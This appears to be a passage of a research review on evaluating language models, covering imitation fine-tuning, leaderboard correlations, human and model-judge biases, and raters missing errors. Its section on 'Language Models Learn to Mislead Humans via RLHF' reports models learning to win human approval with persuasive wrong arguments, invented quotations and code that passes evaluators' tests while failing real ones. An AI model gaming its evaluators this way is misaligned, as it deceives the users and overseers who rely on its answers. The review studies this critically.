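| First turns only | 184 million | 44.1 | 6.04 |
| Full conversations | 370 million | 47.1 | 6.00 |

A judged score can miss progress as well as exaggerate it. Increasing the training data from 4.8 million tokens to 370 million raised MMLU by nearly ten points but MT-Bench by only 0.05. A developer who looked only at MT-Bench would have stopped at 3,000 conversations and missed the improvement in MMLU.

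The 7B version of Alpaca did better on MMLU than the model trained on selected conversations but worse on MT-Bench, although the two training datasets have roughly the same number of tokens. The 13B version of Alpaca showed the same pattern.

A judged benchmark can still reveal a gap when its results are split by subject. Zheng and colleagues give the average win rate of several models in each MT-Bench category. Vicuna-13B was not far behind GPT-3.5 in writing (39.7% against 50.9%) or science and engineering (47.0% against 52.8%), but the gap was much larger in maths (18.0% against 63.8%). A single average across categories would hide how far behind the copy was in maths. This pattern fits the idea that many prompts in the imitation study were too easy to expose the copies' weaknesses.

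### Why did MMLU rise here and not in the imitation study?

Gudibande and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaMA on ShareGPT conversations, among other sources, but found no gain on MMLU. They concluded that broad imitation mostly changes a model's style. That conclusion is too strong if ShareGPT can add 12 points to a 7B model's MMLU accuracy.

One possible cause is the test format. In the version with five examples, the prompt shows five solved questions before the real one. In the version with none, an untuned base model has to guess that it should continue with an answer letter. Fine-tuning teaches it to answer questions, which can raise its score even if it knows no more than before. Wang and colleagues tested both versions, so their five-example results can be compared with those of Zheng and colleagues, who also used five examples.

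| Study | Base model | Examples in the prompt | MMLU before ShareGPT | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | LLaMA 7B | 5 | 35.2 | 47.1 |
| Zheng and colleagues | LLaMA 13B | 5 | 47.0 | 52.1 |
| Wang and colleagues | LLaMA 7B | 0 | 31.5 | 44.5 |
| Wang and colleagues | LLaMA 7B | 5 | 33.8 | 39.5 |
| Wang and colleagues | LLaMA 13B | 0 | 42.3 | 49.3 |
| Wang and colleagues | LLaMA 13B | 5 | 46.4 | 47.7 |
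| Wang and colleagues | LLaMA 65B | 0 | 58.7 | 61.3 |
| Wang and colleagues | LLaMA 65B | 5 | 63.3 | 62.8 |

In the study by Wang and colleagues, the 13B model gained 7.0 points without examples in the prompt but only 1.3 with them. Most of the apparent gain in knowledge therefore came from learning how to take the test. The 65B model's small gain disappeared with examples.

Format can't be the whole explanation. Zheng and colleagues included five examples and still saw gains of 11.9 points at 7B and 5.1 at 13B. Their training also differed from the other studies'. They filtered out low-quality conversations and trained on the data three times, whereas Wang and colleagues did no further filtering of the public copy they used and trained on it twice. Zheng and colleagues also had much more data than Gudibande and colleagues, with 125,000 ShareGPT conversations compared with about 50,000. But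 quantity alone doesn't account for the conflict, because Zheng and colleagues already saw a gain of 8.9 points with 184 million tokens, not far above Gudibande and colleagues' maximum of 150 million. The mix of data may also matter, since only part of the Gudibande data came from ShareGPT.

None of these studies varied one factor at a time between the two set-ups, so the cause is still uncertain. The most likely explanation is the one Gudibande and colleagues gave for targeted imitation, that fine-tuning helps a model use knowledge it already has.

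Wang and colleagues were more hopeful about imitation than Gudibande and colleagues. Because results varied so much between datasets, they thought imitation could bring large improvements if the data covered enough skills. Training on ShareGPT alone raised the 13B model's GSM8K score from 14.5% to 27.0%, but lowered its TyDiQA score from 43.2 to 30.5. But they agreed that a better base model helps on every measure, and none of their models matched ChatGPT overall.

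### Correlations across eight models

Feuer and colleagues looked for the gap among stronger models by comparing eight top-performing models' scores on four leaderboards. LiveBench and HELM use questions with known answers, Arena-Hard uses a model judge, and Chatbot Arena uses public votes. A correlation of 1 means that the scores on two leaderboards rise together in a perfectly straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. The table adds an approximate 95% confidence interval, calculated with the standard formula for eight data points.

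| Pair of leaderboards | Correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| LiveBench and HELM | 0.94 | 0.70 to 0.99 |
| Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena | 0.81 | 0.25 to 0.96 |
| HELM and Chatbot Arena | 0.68 | −0.05 to 0.94 |
| LiveBench and Chatbot Arena | 0.65 | −0.10 to 0.93 |
| LiveBench and Arena-Hard | 0.51 | −0.30 to 0.89 |
| HELM and Arena-Hard | 0.40 | −0.42 to 0.86 |

The two standard benchmarks agree closely with each other, and so do the two preference leaderboards, but the benchmarks agree less closely with the leaderboards. This pattern would be expected if preferences and correctness were separate qualities.

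Eight models are too few to estimate how much weaker HELM's agreement with Arena-Hard is than Chatbot Arena's. The data are compatible with a relationship between HELM and Arena-Hard anywhere from moderately negative to strongly positive. The intervals are wide enough that HELM could agree with Arena-Hard as well as Chatbot Arena does.

Some of the differences between the correlations are more reliable than any single correlation, because all the correlations come from the same eight models. HELM agreed more closely with LiveBench than with Arena-Hard, and Williams's test, which compares two correlations that share a variable, gives a p-value of about 0.02 for that difference. Arena-Hard agreed more closely with Chatbot Arena than with HELM, but the p-value is about 0.09, which is weak evidence. Both p-values are calculated as if the eight models were a random sample, which they weren't.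 Choosing only top models also tends to lower correlations, because the real differences between the models are small and noise has a larger effect. All four leaderboards would probably have agreed better if they had included poor models too.

Feuer and colleagues report a similar but less even split on BenchBench, a leaderboard that scores each benchmark by its agreement with a chosen group of others. Against a group of standard benchmarks, the best standard benchmark scores 2.2 and the best preference benchmark 0.69. Against a group of preference benchmarks, the best preference benchmark scores 1.8 and the best standard one 1.4.

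A low correlation also doesn't prove that the judge is at fault. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) point out that standard benchmarks often contradict each other, even when they are meant to test similar skills. They propose fine-tuning every model on the same benchmark-specific material before testing, so that none has an advantage from having seen similar tasks. HELM and LiveBench may agree unusually well for two standard benchmarks, which would make the contrast with Arena-Hard look sharper than it generally is.

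### Preference training moved the judge most

Another experiment by Feuer and colleagues avoids the small-sample problem by comparing models before and after one extra stage of training. They took three models already fine-tuned to follow instructions and trained them further with direct preference optimisation (DPO). This method uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one.

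They assembled SOS-Bench to measure the effect. It combines existing benchmarks, with about 152,000 test items in total, and gives separate scores for world knowledge, instruction following and safety. The world knowledge score also covers coding, maths and reasoning.

| Model | Arena-Hard | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie | 18.0 → 40.8 | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 |
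| Tülu 2 data | 4.3 → 12.4 | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 |
| UltraChat | 9.2 → 13.8 | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 |

Magpie's Arena-Hard score more than doubled, while its world knowledge score fell by 1.8 points. That drop is small, but each knowledge score has a margin of error of only 0.5 points, and all three models' knowledge scores fell. The changes in instruction following are within the margin of error of about 3.5 points. Safety improved, most clearly for Magpie.

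So the extra training did some good, and a judge could reasonably prefer the new answers. But the model had also become slightly worse at questions with known answers, which nobody could tell from its jump of nearly 23 points on Arena-Hard. The size of the jump for UltraChat is less certain, because Feuer and colleagues give its starting Arena-Hard score as 9.2 in one table and 4.36 in another.

They also tried four other methods of preference training on UltraChat. The three methods with the highest Arena-Hard scores, including DPO, had the lowest scores for world knowledge. But ORPO raised the Arena-Hard score to 11.5 without reducing world knowledge, which stayed at 23.6, although safety fell by almost five points.

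For the earlier fine-tuning stage, Feuer and colleagues found a result similar to that of Zheng and colleagues. Across many fine-tuned models, those with larger training sets tended to score higher on world knowledge, instruction following and safety, and Arena-Hard was the only measure that didn't follow this pattern. Feuer and colleagues also replaced Arena-Hard's carefully chosen prompts with questions from non-technical Reddit forums such as AskHistorians, and the ranking of models hardly changed. If Arena-Hard mainly measured technical knowledge, the ranking should have changed more. But a model that is better at everything would also keep its rank, so this test alone can't show that style was responsible.

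These results all come from one judged benchmark and, for preference training, one preference dataset. The models were also small, and Feuer and colleagues note earlier work in which only small models lost ability during preference training. They warn against assuming that every benchmark with a model judge will behave the same way.

### When preferences do track accuracy

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *Correct Looks Better* by Remeli and Hardt (2026), who tested whether a judge with no answer key can rank models in the same order as a benchmark that has one. They used five standard benchmarks: GSM8K, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a set of reasoning tasks) and SimpleQA (short factual questions). They removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions so that models had to write out an answer. Then they had a judge model choose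 between pairs of answers, converted its choices into Bradley–Terry strengths, and compared the resulting ranking with the ranking by accuracy.

The main judge was gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small open model from OpenAI. On four of the benchmarks, its judgements put only 6% to 9% of model pairs in the wrong order. For the 12 models on MMLU-Pro, that is about four pairs out of 66. Differences in strength between models also matched differences in accuracy fairly well. Averaged over all five benchmarks, the correlation between strength and accuracy was 0.88 with this judge and 0.93 with o3, a stronger one.

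Correcting for length, formatting and the judge's preference for its own model family made little difference. This is surprising because in almost 58% of comparisons both answers were right or both were wrong, so the judge couldn't choose between them by correctness. Remeli and Hardt found that a ranking based only on these comparisons still put 84% of model pairs in the right order.

Part of the reason was a fault they call echo, in which a model gives its final answer and then keeps repeating itself. Weaker models did this more often. To test whether it affected the judge, the researchers added repeated text to one answer in each of 500 pairs. When both answers were right or both were wrong, adding it to the first answer cut that answer's chance of winning from 65% to 29%, and adding it to the second raised the first answer's chance to 81%. When only one answer was correct, the repetition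 had no clear effect.

It is reassuring that the judge relied on correctness where it could, but otherwise it used a surface feature that happened to go with accuracy. A developer could stop a model from repeating itself without making it more accurate, and that feature would then no longer indicate accuracy. Remeli and Hardt didn't test models that developers had optimised to win comparisons.

SimpleQA was the exception, with 11 of 55 model pairs (20%) in the wrong order. The judge could answer only 4.9% of the questions itself, so it usually could not know which answer was right. Comparing answers still worked better than asking the same judge to mark each one as correct or incorrect, which put 38% of pairs in the wrong order. SimpleQA tests factual recall, as does Natural Questions, where the broad imitation models had done badly.

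Remeli and Hardt's set-up helps to explain why their results look so much better than AlpacaEval's in the study by Wang and colleagues. They asked the judge to pick the answer it was more confident was correct, while AlpacaEval's judge picks the one it prefers. All their questions had a right answer, and they say their results may not extend to open-ended tasks. They also removed models whose accuracy was within one percentage point of another's, but found that this had only a limited effect.

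The accuracy of a judge's ranking also depends on how widely the models range in ability. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) argue that a judge can be inconsistent on many individual comparisons and still rank models accurately. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a lead of 20 Elo points means winning only 53% of the time, so the judge's choices between such close models should look almost random. Swapping two neighbours also barely changes the whole ranking. Its accuracy depends largely on pairs that are far apart, which are easier to judge. Zheng and colleagues (2023) likewise found that agreement between GPT-4 and human raters rose from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. Remeli and Hardt's models ranged from Qwen3 0.6B to Claude Opus 4, which gave the judge many easy pairs, whereas the eight models on Feuer and colleagues' leaderboards were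 all near the top.

But distance doesn't explain the reversals Wang and colleagues found. The 7B ShareGPT model and the 65B Tülu were nearly 50 points apart on GSM8K, and GPT-4 still gave them almost the same win rate. Those models were trained on datasets with very different answer styles, and the prompts were mostly open-ended. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) reports that a judge's ranking can also depend on which company's model does the judging. The study was preregistered, meaning the researchers committed to their analysis before collecting the results.

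## Why do people approve wrong answers?

The crowd workers who rated the copies of ChatGPT so highly may have overlooked mistakes, but nobody checked the answers they saw. In other experiments, researchers checked the answers and found that raters missed many errors, especially in confident writing. The most likely reason is that checking an answer takes far longer than reading it.

### The cost of checking

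People can see within seconds that an answer is long, tidy and confident, but to find out whether it is right, they have to look things up. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), raters used web search to check single sentences from Gemini's answers and got through about 25 an hour. At that speed, checking two 20-sentence answers for a pairwise comparison would take 96 minutes.

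Raters who can't spend that long judge answers by their appearance. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes evaluators who rewarded dense answers with many references, whether or not the references were credible or relevant. Some raters barely read the text. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), which used long texts, only 24% of crowd workers passed a deliberately simple attention check, even though passing earned them a bonus.

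Models hedge only slightly more when they are unsure, so tone is a weak guide to whether an answer is right. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that models' hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and their unhedged answers 40.2%, but 75.3% of the wrong answers had no hedge. Someone who used tone to pick the wrong answer from a pair, one right and one wrong, would succeed about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

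### Confident answers and missed errors

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested how much correctness contributes to a rater's overall verdict. The researchers collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers, most of them written by four chat models. One group of crowd workers rated the overall quality of each text from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they liked. A second group checked each text for ten kinds of error, such as a factual mistake, repetition or a refusal to do what the prompt asked.

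The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the quality score. Refusals lowered it most. Factual errors and misreporting of the prompt lowered it much less, and four rare kinds of error had no effect.

The small weight for factual errors could mean that the first group didn't mind them or didn't notice them. The weight may also be too small, because the second group missed some errors, and mislabelled texts pull a regression weight towards zero.

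Some of the texts in the experiment answered a different prompt from the one shown. The error raters correctly marked these texts as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in them, even though being off topic doesn't make a statement false. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form a general impression first, which then affects how they judge the details.

In a second experiment, the researchers told the models to write either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or in a cautious and uncertain way. In other conditions, they told the models to use simple or complex language. Crowd workers rated the resulting 1,500 answers. The researchers carefully checked 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table shows the percentage of answers, excluding refusals, in which each group found factual errors.

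| Instruction to the model | Crowd workers | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 4.3 | 20.3 |
| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 |
| Assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 |
| Simple language | 5.1 | 25.0 |
| Complex language | 4.4 | 18.6 |

The crowd workers reported fewer errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones, but the authors found about twice as many. Complex language made little difference to the crowd workers.

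The authors' column has only about 60 answers per row, so it is less precise than the crowd workers' column, which has up to 300. Its figures for assertive and cautious answers are consistent with 14 errors in 57 answers and 6 in 48, too few to show that assertive answers were less accurate. The authors also knew what they hoped to find, and could often have guessed from the tone which instruction the model had received. They admit that their labels are "not strictly an unbiased set of ratings". Still, it would take a lot of bias to turn 4.3% into 20.3% for the ordinary answers.

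The crowd workers had very little time. Hosking and colleagues told them to check facts with Google or Wikipedia, but paid £0.60 for each pair of answers. The median worker earned over £13 an hour, and so took under three minutes to read the prompt and both answers and make 14 decisions about errors. These workers could probably have found many more errors than they did.

Ratings of quality and assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68. Assertiveness may raise quality ratings, or people may find good answers more assertive. Models told to be assertive got slightly higher quality scores than models without that instruction, and models told to be cautious got the lowest, which is some evidence that tone matters. But the cautious instruction also changed the content of the answers, and raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%.

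*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) separated tone from content more cleanly. The researchers took sound AI-written explanations of moral judgements, planted an error in most of them, and varied only the words that express certainty, such as "clearly" or "perhaps". Each of 800 participants read one explanation and said whether it contained an error. Confident wording cut the odds that they reported one by about 39% compared with neutral wording, which would lower a detection rate of 66% to about 54%. It hardly changed how much people agreed with the verdict or trusted the system, so a survey about trust would have missed the effect.

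Participants reported an error in 69% of explanations with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39% of those with a missing step. They also reported errors in about 16% of the sound explanations, so some of the correct reports were probably guesses. People may also accept moral judgements with less scrutiny than factual claims.

Hedging helps people reject wrong statements only if the hedges are on those statements. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) added hedges to exactly the statements that were wrong, and acceptance of those statements fell from 59% to 34%. When it used the AI's own uncertainty to place the hedges, 13 of the 42 hedged statements were correct. Acceptance then fell by similar amounts for wrong and correct statements, and neither fall was statistically significant.

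### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Developers often train chat models on human preferences, so raters' weaknesses can affect the models too. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer trains a reward model to predict people's verdicts, then trains the chat model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether this training makes a model more accurate or only more convincing.

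The researchers used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model with 7 billion parameters chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide whether the choice was right. They could read the passage, and they earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge a program written by another model of the same size, and could run it on their own tests.

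Wen and colleagues trained the reading model with two different rewards, one based on Chatbot Arena votes and the other on people's judgements of arguments about the same kind of question. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This imitated their evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

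| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved | Evaluators' error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Reading, task-specific judgements | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely improved. The third column is the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that evaluators approved. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, about 100 in each case. Otherwise the rate could have changed just because the model was failing on different questions. The reading task had only two options, so a model that was wrong both times had picked the same wrong option twice. The rise in that task's false positive rate, from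 46.7% to 70.2%, must therefore come from the model's arguments.

After RLHF, the reading model's arguments were more consistent, and its invented quotations and statistics were more believable. The wrong programs were harder to read and better at passing the tests that evaluators wrote. One of them passed every test its evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's, but often failed the first test a person wrote. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540), so their mistakes weren't due to a lack of effort.

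The three-minute limit matters a great deal in the reading task, because the passages average about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words) and most adults would need about 15 minutes to read one. Evaluators mostly had to judge the model's argument instead. Even before RLHF, they were wrong over 40% of the time, when guessing would make them wrong about half the time. This may resemble how a busy rater works, but it doesn't show how often a careful reader would approve the same answers.

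### A flaw in the reading experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found a more serious problem. During training, the code cut the passages so short that 86–88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question, according to GPT-4o. The reward models were never given the passages, so they could not recognise a right answer. The chat model could rarely work one out, so it could raise its score almost only by making better arguments.

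Chandna and colleagues repeated the training that used Chatbot Arena votes, this time with complete passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but went back to passages with missing text, accuracy stayed close to chance.

Wen's group replied that they withheld the information by design, because real judges can't read everything either. That is a reasonable argument for limiting the reward model, but a developer would normally let the chat model read the passage it is asked about. The programming experiment has a milder version of this fault. Its code cut short about 30% of the problem descriptions and limited the programs to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged dense code.

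The critique undermines the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading, though Chandna and colleagues accept that training on users' approval has done so in real products. But the evaluators still approved 70% of the wrong answers when time was short and the arguments were persuasive, whatever the cause of that persuasiveness. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human part of the experiment, so we don't know how convincing their more accurate model's mistakes would be.

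### How much do expertise, time and search tools help?

People still misjudge many sentences when they can search the web. Jain and colleagues' raters judged 75.1% of the sentences correctly when they worked alone with a search engine. Taking the majority verdict of several raters raised this to 80.6%. Individual raters reached 82.7% in a later round, after more practice, but they also took almost twice as long per sentence on average, so practice may not explain all of the improvement.

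Specialists can do badly when the claims are hard. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD students to check AI-written research reports in their own fields. The researchers hid 143 claims with known answers in the material, 120 of which contained planted errors. The students judged only 60.8% of these claims correctly, while rejecting every claim would have scored 84%. They did this badly although they were highly confident and a bonus scheme tied their full pay to the hidden test. Only 23 of the claims were true, so at least 33 of the students' roughly 56 mistakes must have been approvals of planted errors.

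These claims were much harder to check than most chat answers. But experts can also miss an error because they don't think to look for it. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) describes domain experts who overlooked invented citations, probably because they didn't know models often invent them and had little time to look them up.

AI assistance can make raters better or worse, depending on what it shows them. Jain and colleagues tested raters on the 280 sentences their AI fact-checker was least sure about. Search results and quoted evidence raised individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%, but adding the AI's reasoning and verdict removed the benefit because people followed the AI when it was wrong. The evidence also stopped helping once raters had more practice. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) similarly reports that retrieved passages and AI explanations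 both made checking faster, but the explanations made people worse at noticing wrong answers.

Huang and colleagues got much better results when they showed experts an AI's verdict and its evidence. The experts' accuracy rose from 60.8% to 90.9% over three further rounds, each with stronger AI systems. A wrong AI verdict misled them on only 2.8% of the claims. One possible reason is that the experts had already recorded their own verdicts, while Jain's raters saw the AI's view before they decided. Jain and colleagues cite earlier evidence that making people decide first reduces over-reliance. The experts also had several chances to reconsider the same claims.

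None of these experiments varied the time limit alone, so the value of extra time is hard to estimate. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), people who took longer on a question weren't clearly more accurate, but they may have spent longer on harder questions.

Thorough checking takes a long time. Huang and colleagues needed more than 400 expert-hours to check 944 claims, or about 25 minutes per claim including the later rounds. At that rate, comparing two answers with 20 claims each would take about 17 hours.

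## Why do model judges make similar mistakes?

Crowd workers missed errors because they were short of time. A model judge can read a long answer in seconds, but it often can't recognise the right answer to a question it would get wrong itself. Its training on human preferences may also have taught it to overlook what people overlook. Model judges agree with people remarkably often, but they would also do that if they made the same mistakes.

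### The case for GPT-4 as a judge

The best evidence for model judges comes from Zheng and colleagues. They asked 58 experts, mostly graduate students, to compare six models' answers to the MT-Bench questions, and had GPT-4 compare the same answers. When neither judge called a tie, GPT-4 agreed with an expert 85% of the time, and two experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. Guessing would give 50% agreement without ties and 33% with them.

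A model can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other if it is good at predicting the typical opinion, as GPT-4 was. Suppose each expert independently sides with the majority 90% of the time. Two experts then agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), while a judge that always sides with the majority agrees with any one expert 90% of the time.

The 85% figure excludes many of GPT-4's least reliable verdicts. Zheng and colleagues counted a tie whenever GPT-4's choice changed with the order of the answers, then removed the ties, which left only 859 of the 1,343 votes.

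The experts also found GPT-4's explanations convincing. When an expert disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them its judgement. Experts called it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their own vote in 34%. Some experts had probably missed something, but Wen and colleagues found that arguments for wrong answers can also convince people.

### How a judge and a rater can be wrong together

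Suppose a judge and a human rater are each right with probability p, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability

p² + (1 − p)²

If two equally accurate judges choose between two answers, make independent errors and do better than chance, they must each be right about 92% of the time to agree 85% of the time. So 85% agreement would be excellent evidence of accuracy if their errors really were independent.

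Now take 100 hypothetical pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, and suppose the judge and the rater tend to fall for the same mistakes:

| | Judge right | Judge wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rater right | 65 | 8 |
| Rater wrong | 7 | 20 |

They still agree on 85 of the 100 pairs, but the judge is right on only 72 of the 100 and the rater on 73. They are both wrong on 20 of the pairs where they agree, almost a quarter. In those 20 pairs, the answer they chose might be longer and more confident but contain a mistake that neither of them checked. If their accuracy were the same but their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on only about 8 pairs and would agree on about 60. Somebody who saw only the 85% agreement would need an answer key to tell whether the accuracy was 92% or 72%.

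Zheng and colleagues checked GPT-4's verdicts on ten maths questions, showing it answers from LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B in both orders. In 14 of 20 cases, GPT-4 called an incorrect answer correct. It could solve some of these problems when asked separately, but the answers it was judging misled it. Giving the judge a reference answer makes these errors much less common.

Models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions from MMLU. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the three wrong options at random. More accurate models were more likely to choose the same wrong option, even if they came from different companies. Some wrong options are probably more tempting than others, which would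 produce some overlap between any two models.

The researchers then used one model's answers as the key for marking the others. Each judge overrated models weaker than itself and underrated stronger ones. To see why, suppose the judge gets 80 of 100 questions right. A weak model gets 60 right, including 55 that the judge also got right. Both are wrong on 15, and at the 60% rate they give the same wrong answer on 9 of those. The judge therefore accepts 64 answers (55 + 9), four more than the model got right.

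A strong model gets 90 right, including 12 that the judge got wrong. The judge rejects those 12 correct answers but accepts the other 78, plus about 5 mistakes that it shares with the model, for a total of 83. The true gap between the two models is 30 points, but the gap in the judge's marks is only 19. The effect may be smaller when a judge compares two open-ended answers, because it doesn't mark them against its own answer as directly.

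### Order, padding and the judge's own answers

To test whether the order of answers matters, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each MT-Bench question twice, then asked model judges to compare the answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases. In 30% it chose whichever answer came first, and in 5% whichever came second. GPT-3.5 was consistent in only 46% and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, in 24%. This was a hard test because the two answers were often nearly the same. Order should matter less when one answer is clearly better.

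The best current judges have almost no order bias, but others still have a lot. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges released between April 2024 and March 2026 by showing them pairs of MT-Bench answers in both orders. A judge with no order bias would choose each position half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within 0.2 percentage points of that and Claude Opus 4.6 within 0.4. Qwen 3 8B was 19.2 points away, choosing one position about 69% of the time. It also gave almost the same verdicts when it judged the pairs again, so repeating a test doesn't reveal this bias unless the order changes. Newer models weren't always less biased. GPT-4o was 4.5 points away and GPT-5.4 was 8.3.

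To test whether judges favour padding, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, then put the new list before the original so that every point appeared twice. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded answer in 21 of the 23 cases (91.3%), but GPT-4 did so in only 2 (8.7%). GPT-4 could clearly spot plain repetition, but it may still have favoured longer answers, because the AlpacaEval win rates it produced rose closely with the number of unique tokens.

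Norman and colleagues measured length bias as the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict. The correlation was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. They think this bias has shrunk a lot since 2023. It may have, but they used only one judging prompt, and earlier studies measured the bias in other ways. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored about as low as the newest models, so the figures don't show a steady improvement.

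A judge might also favour its own answers. GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate than human voters did, and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher one. But GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself, and the judges favoured some other models too. Zheng and colleagues concluded that they had too little data to say whether self-preference was real. It is hard to measure, since a strong model may prefer its own answers only because they are better.

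Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated a judge's preference for its own answers from its failure to recognise bad ones. They measured how often a judge voted for its own answer when that answer was wrong or worse than its opponent's. Then they replaced it with another model's answer that had also lost to the same opponent. The judges voted for these answers almost as often, which accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference on average. Most of the apparent self-preference was therefore a failure to recognise a bad answer, whichever model had written it.

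Some real self-preference remained, especially in larger models. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers to MMLU questions an average probability of 62%, 19 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers.

Not every model judge favours its own answers. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on pairs of answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored as nearly equal. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three had no clear preference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias against its own answers. But these results depend on GPT-5's and Gemini's scores. If those two overrated Claude's answers, Claude would seem biased against itself even if it judged them accurately.

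Hiding the models' names doesn't always stop judges from favouring their own answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that every judge in a medical evaluation ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and that hiding the names removed only about 8% of the effect. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Chae, Kim and colleagues found that self-preference disappeared when judges didn't know the source, but the models in that study made selections instead of writing text. When the researchers labelled a selection as the judge's own, its score went up whether or not the label was true.

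Model judges may prefer text similar to what they would write themselves, which would explain both results. Recognizing their own text may also matter, since *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports stronger self-preference for outputs that the judge identified as its own. A preference for similar text would help any model trained to imitate the judge. But it can't have been the main reason the copies of ChatGPT did so well, because crowd workers rated them more highly than GPT-4 did.

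### Sarcasm cost more than a wrong fact

Researchers can test more directly what a judge values by changing one thing about an answer and seeing how far its score falls. Feuer and colleagues did this with the Arena-Hard answers of their highest-scoring model, a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B. They told GPT-4o-mini to rewrite every answer in a particular style without changing or removing any factual claims. For another version, they edited the answers themselves to make one salient fact in each wrong, for example by changing "always" to "never".

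| Change to every answer | Fall in score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One salient fact made wrong | 13% |
| As concise as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

These are percentages of the original score. A model that scored 40 would score about 35 if every answer contained a false statement, and less than 2 if its tone were sarcastic.

The sarcastic version changed the whole answer, while the wrong version changed only one fact. People would dislike an obnoxious assistant too, and an answer cut as short as possible may leave out useful explanation. An 8B model's answers probably contained mistakes already, so one more might not change which answer won. But 13% is still a small penalty for a serious error in every answer, and anyone who acted on those answers would care far more about the errors.

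Feuer and colleagues ran this test with one benchmark and one judge template, and used GPT-4o-mini as the judge to save money. GPT-4o-mini is not good at recognising correct answers. Norman and colleagues found that it chose the objectively correct answer in 68% of the pairs in JudgeBench. A stronger judge might well have marked the factual errors down more.

Feuer and colleagues also asked four judges for separate marks on five criteria, and compared these with the models' overall scores. The correlation with the overall score was 0.999 for style, 0.96 for completeness, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness. They concluded that judges give style more weight than correctness, although the prompt didn't ask them to.

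Their follow-up study, *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025), makes that conclusion less certain. It found that a judge's marks for most of these criteria correlated with each other above 0.93. If the marks for style and correctness nearly always rise together, it is hard to know which of them influences the judge. Like Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers, the judge may form a general impression first.

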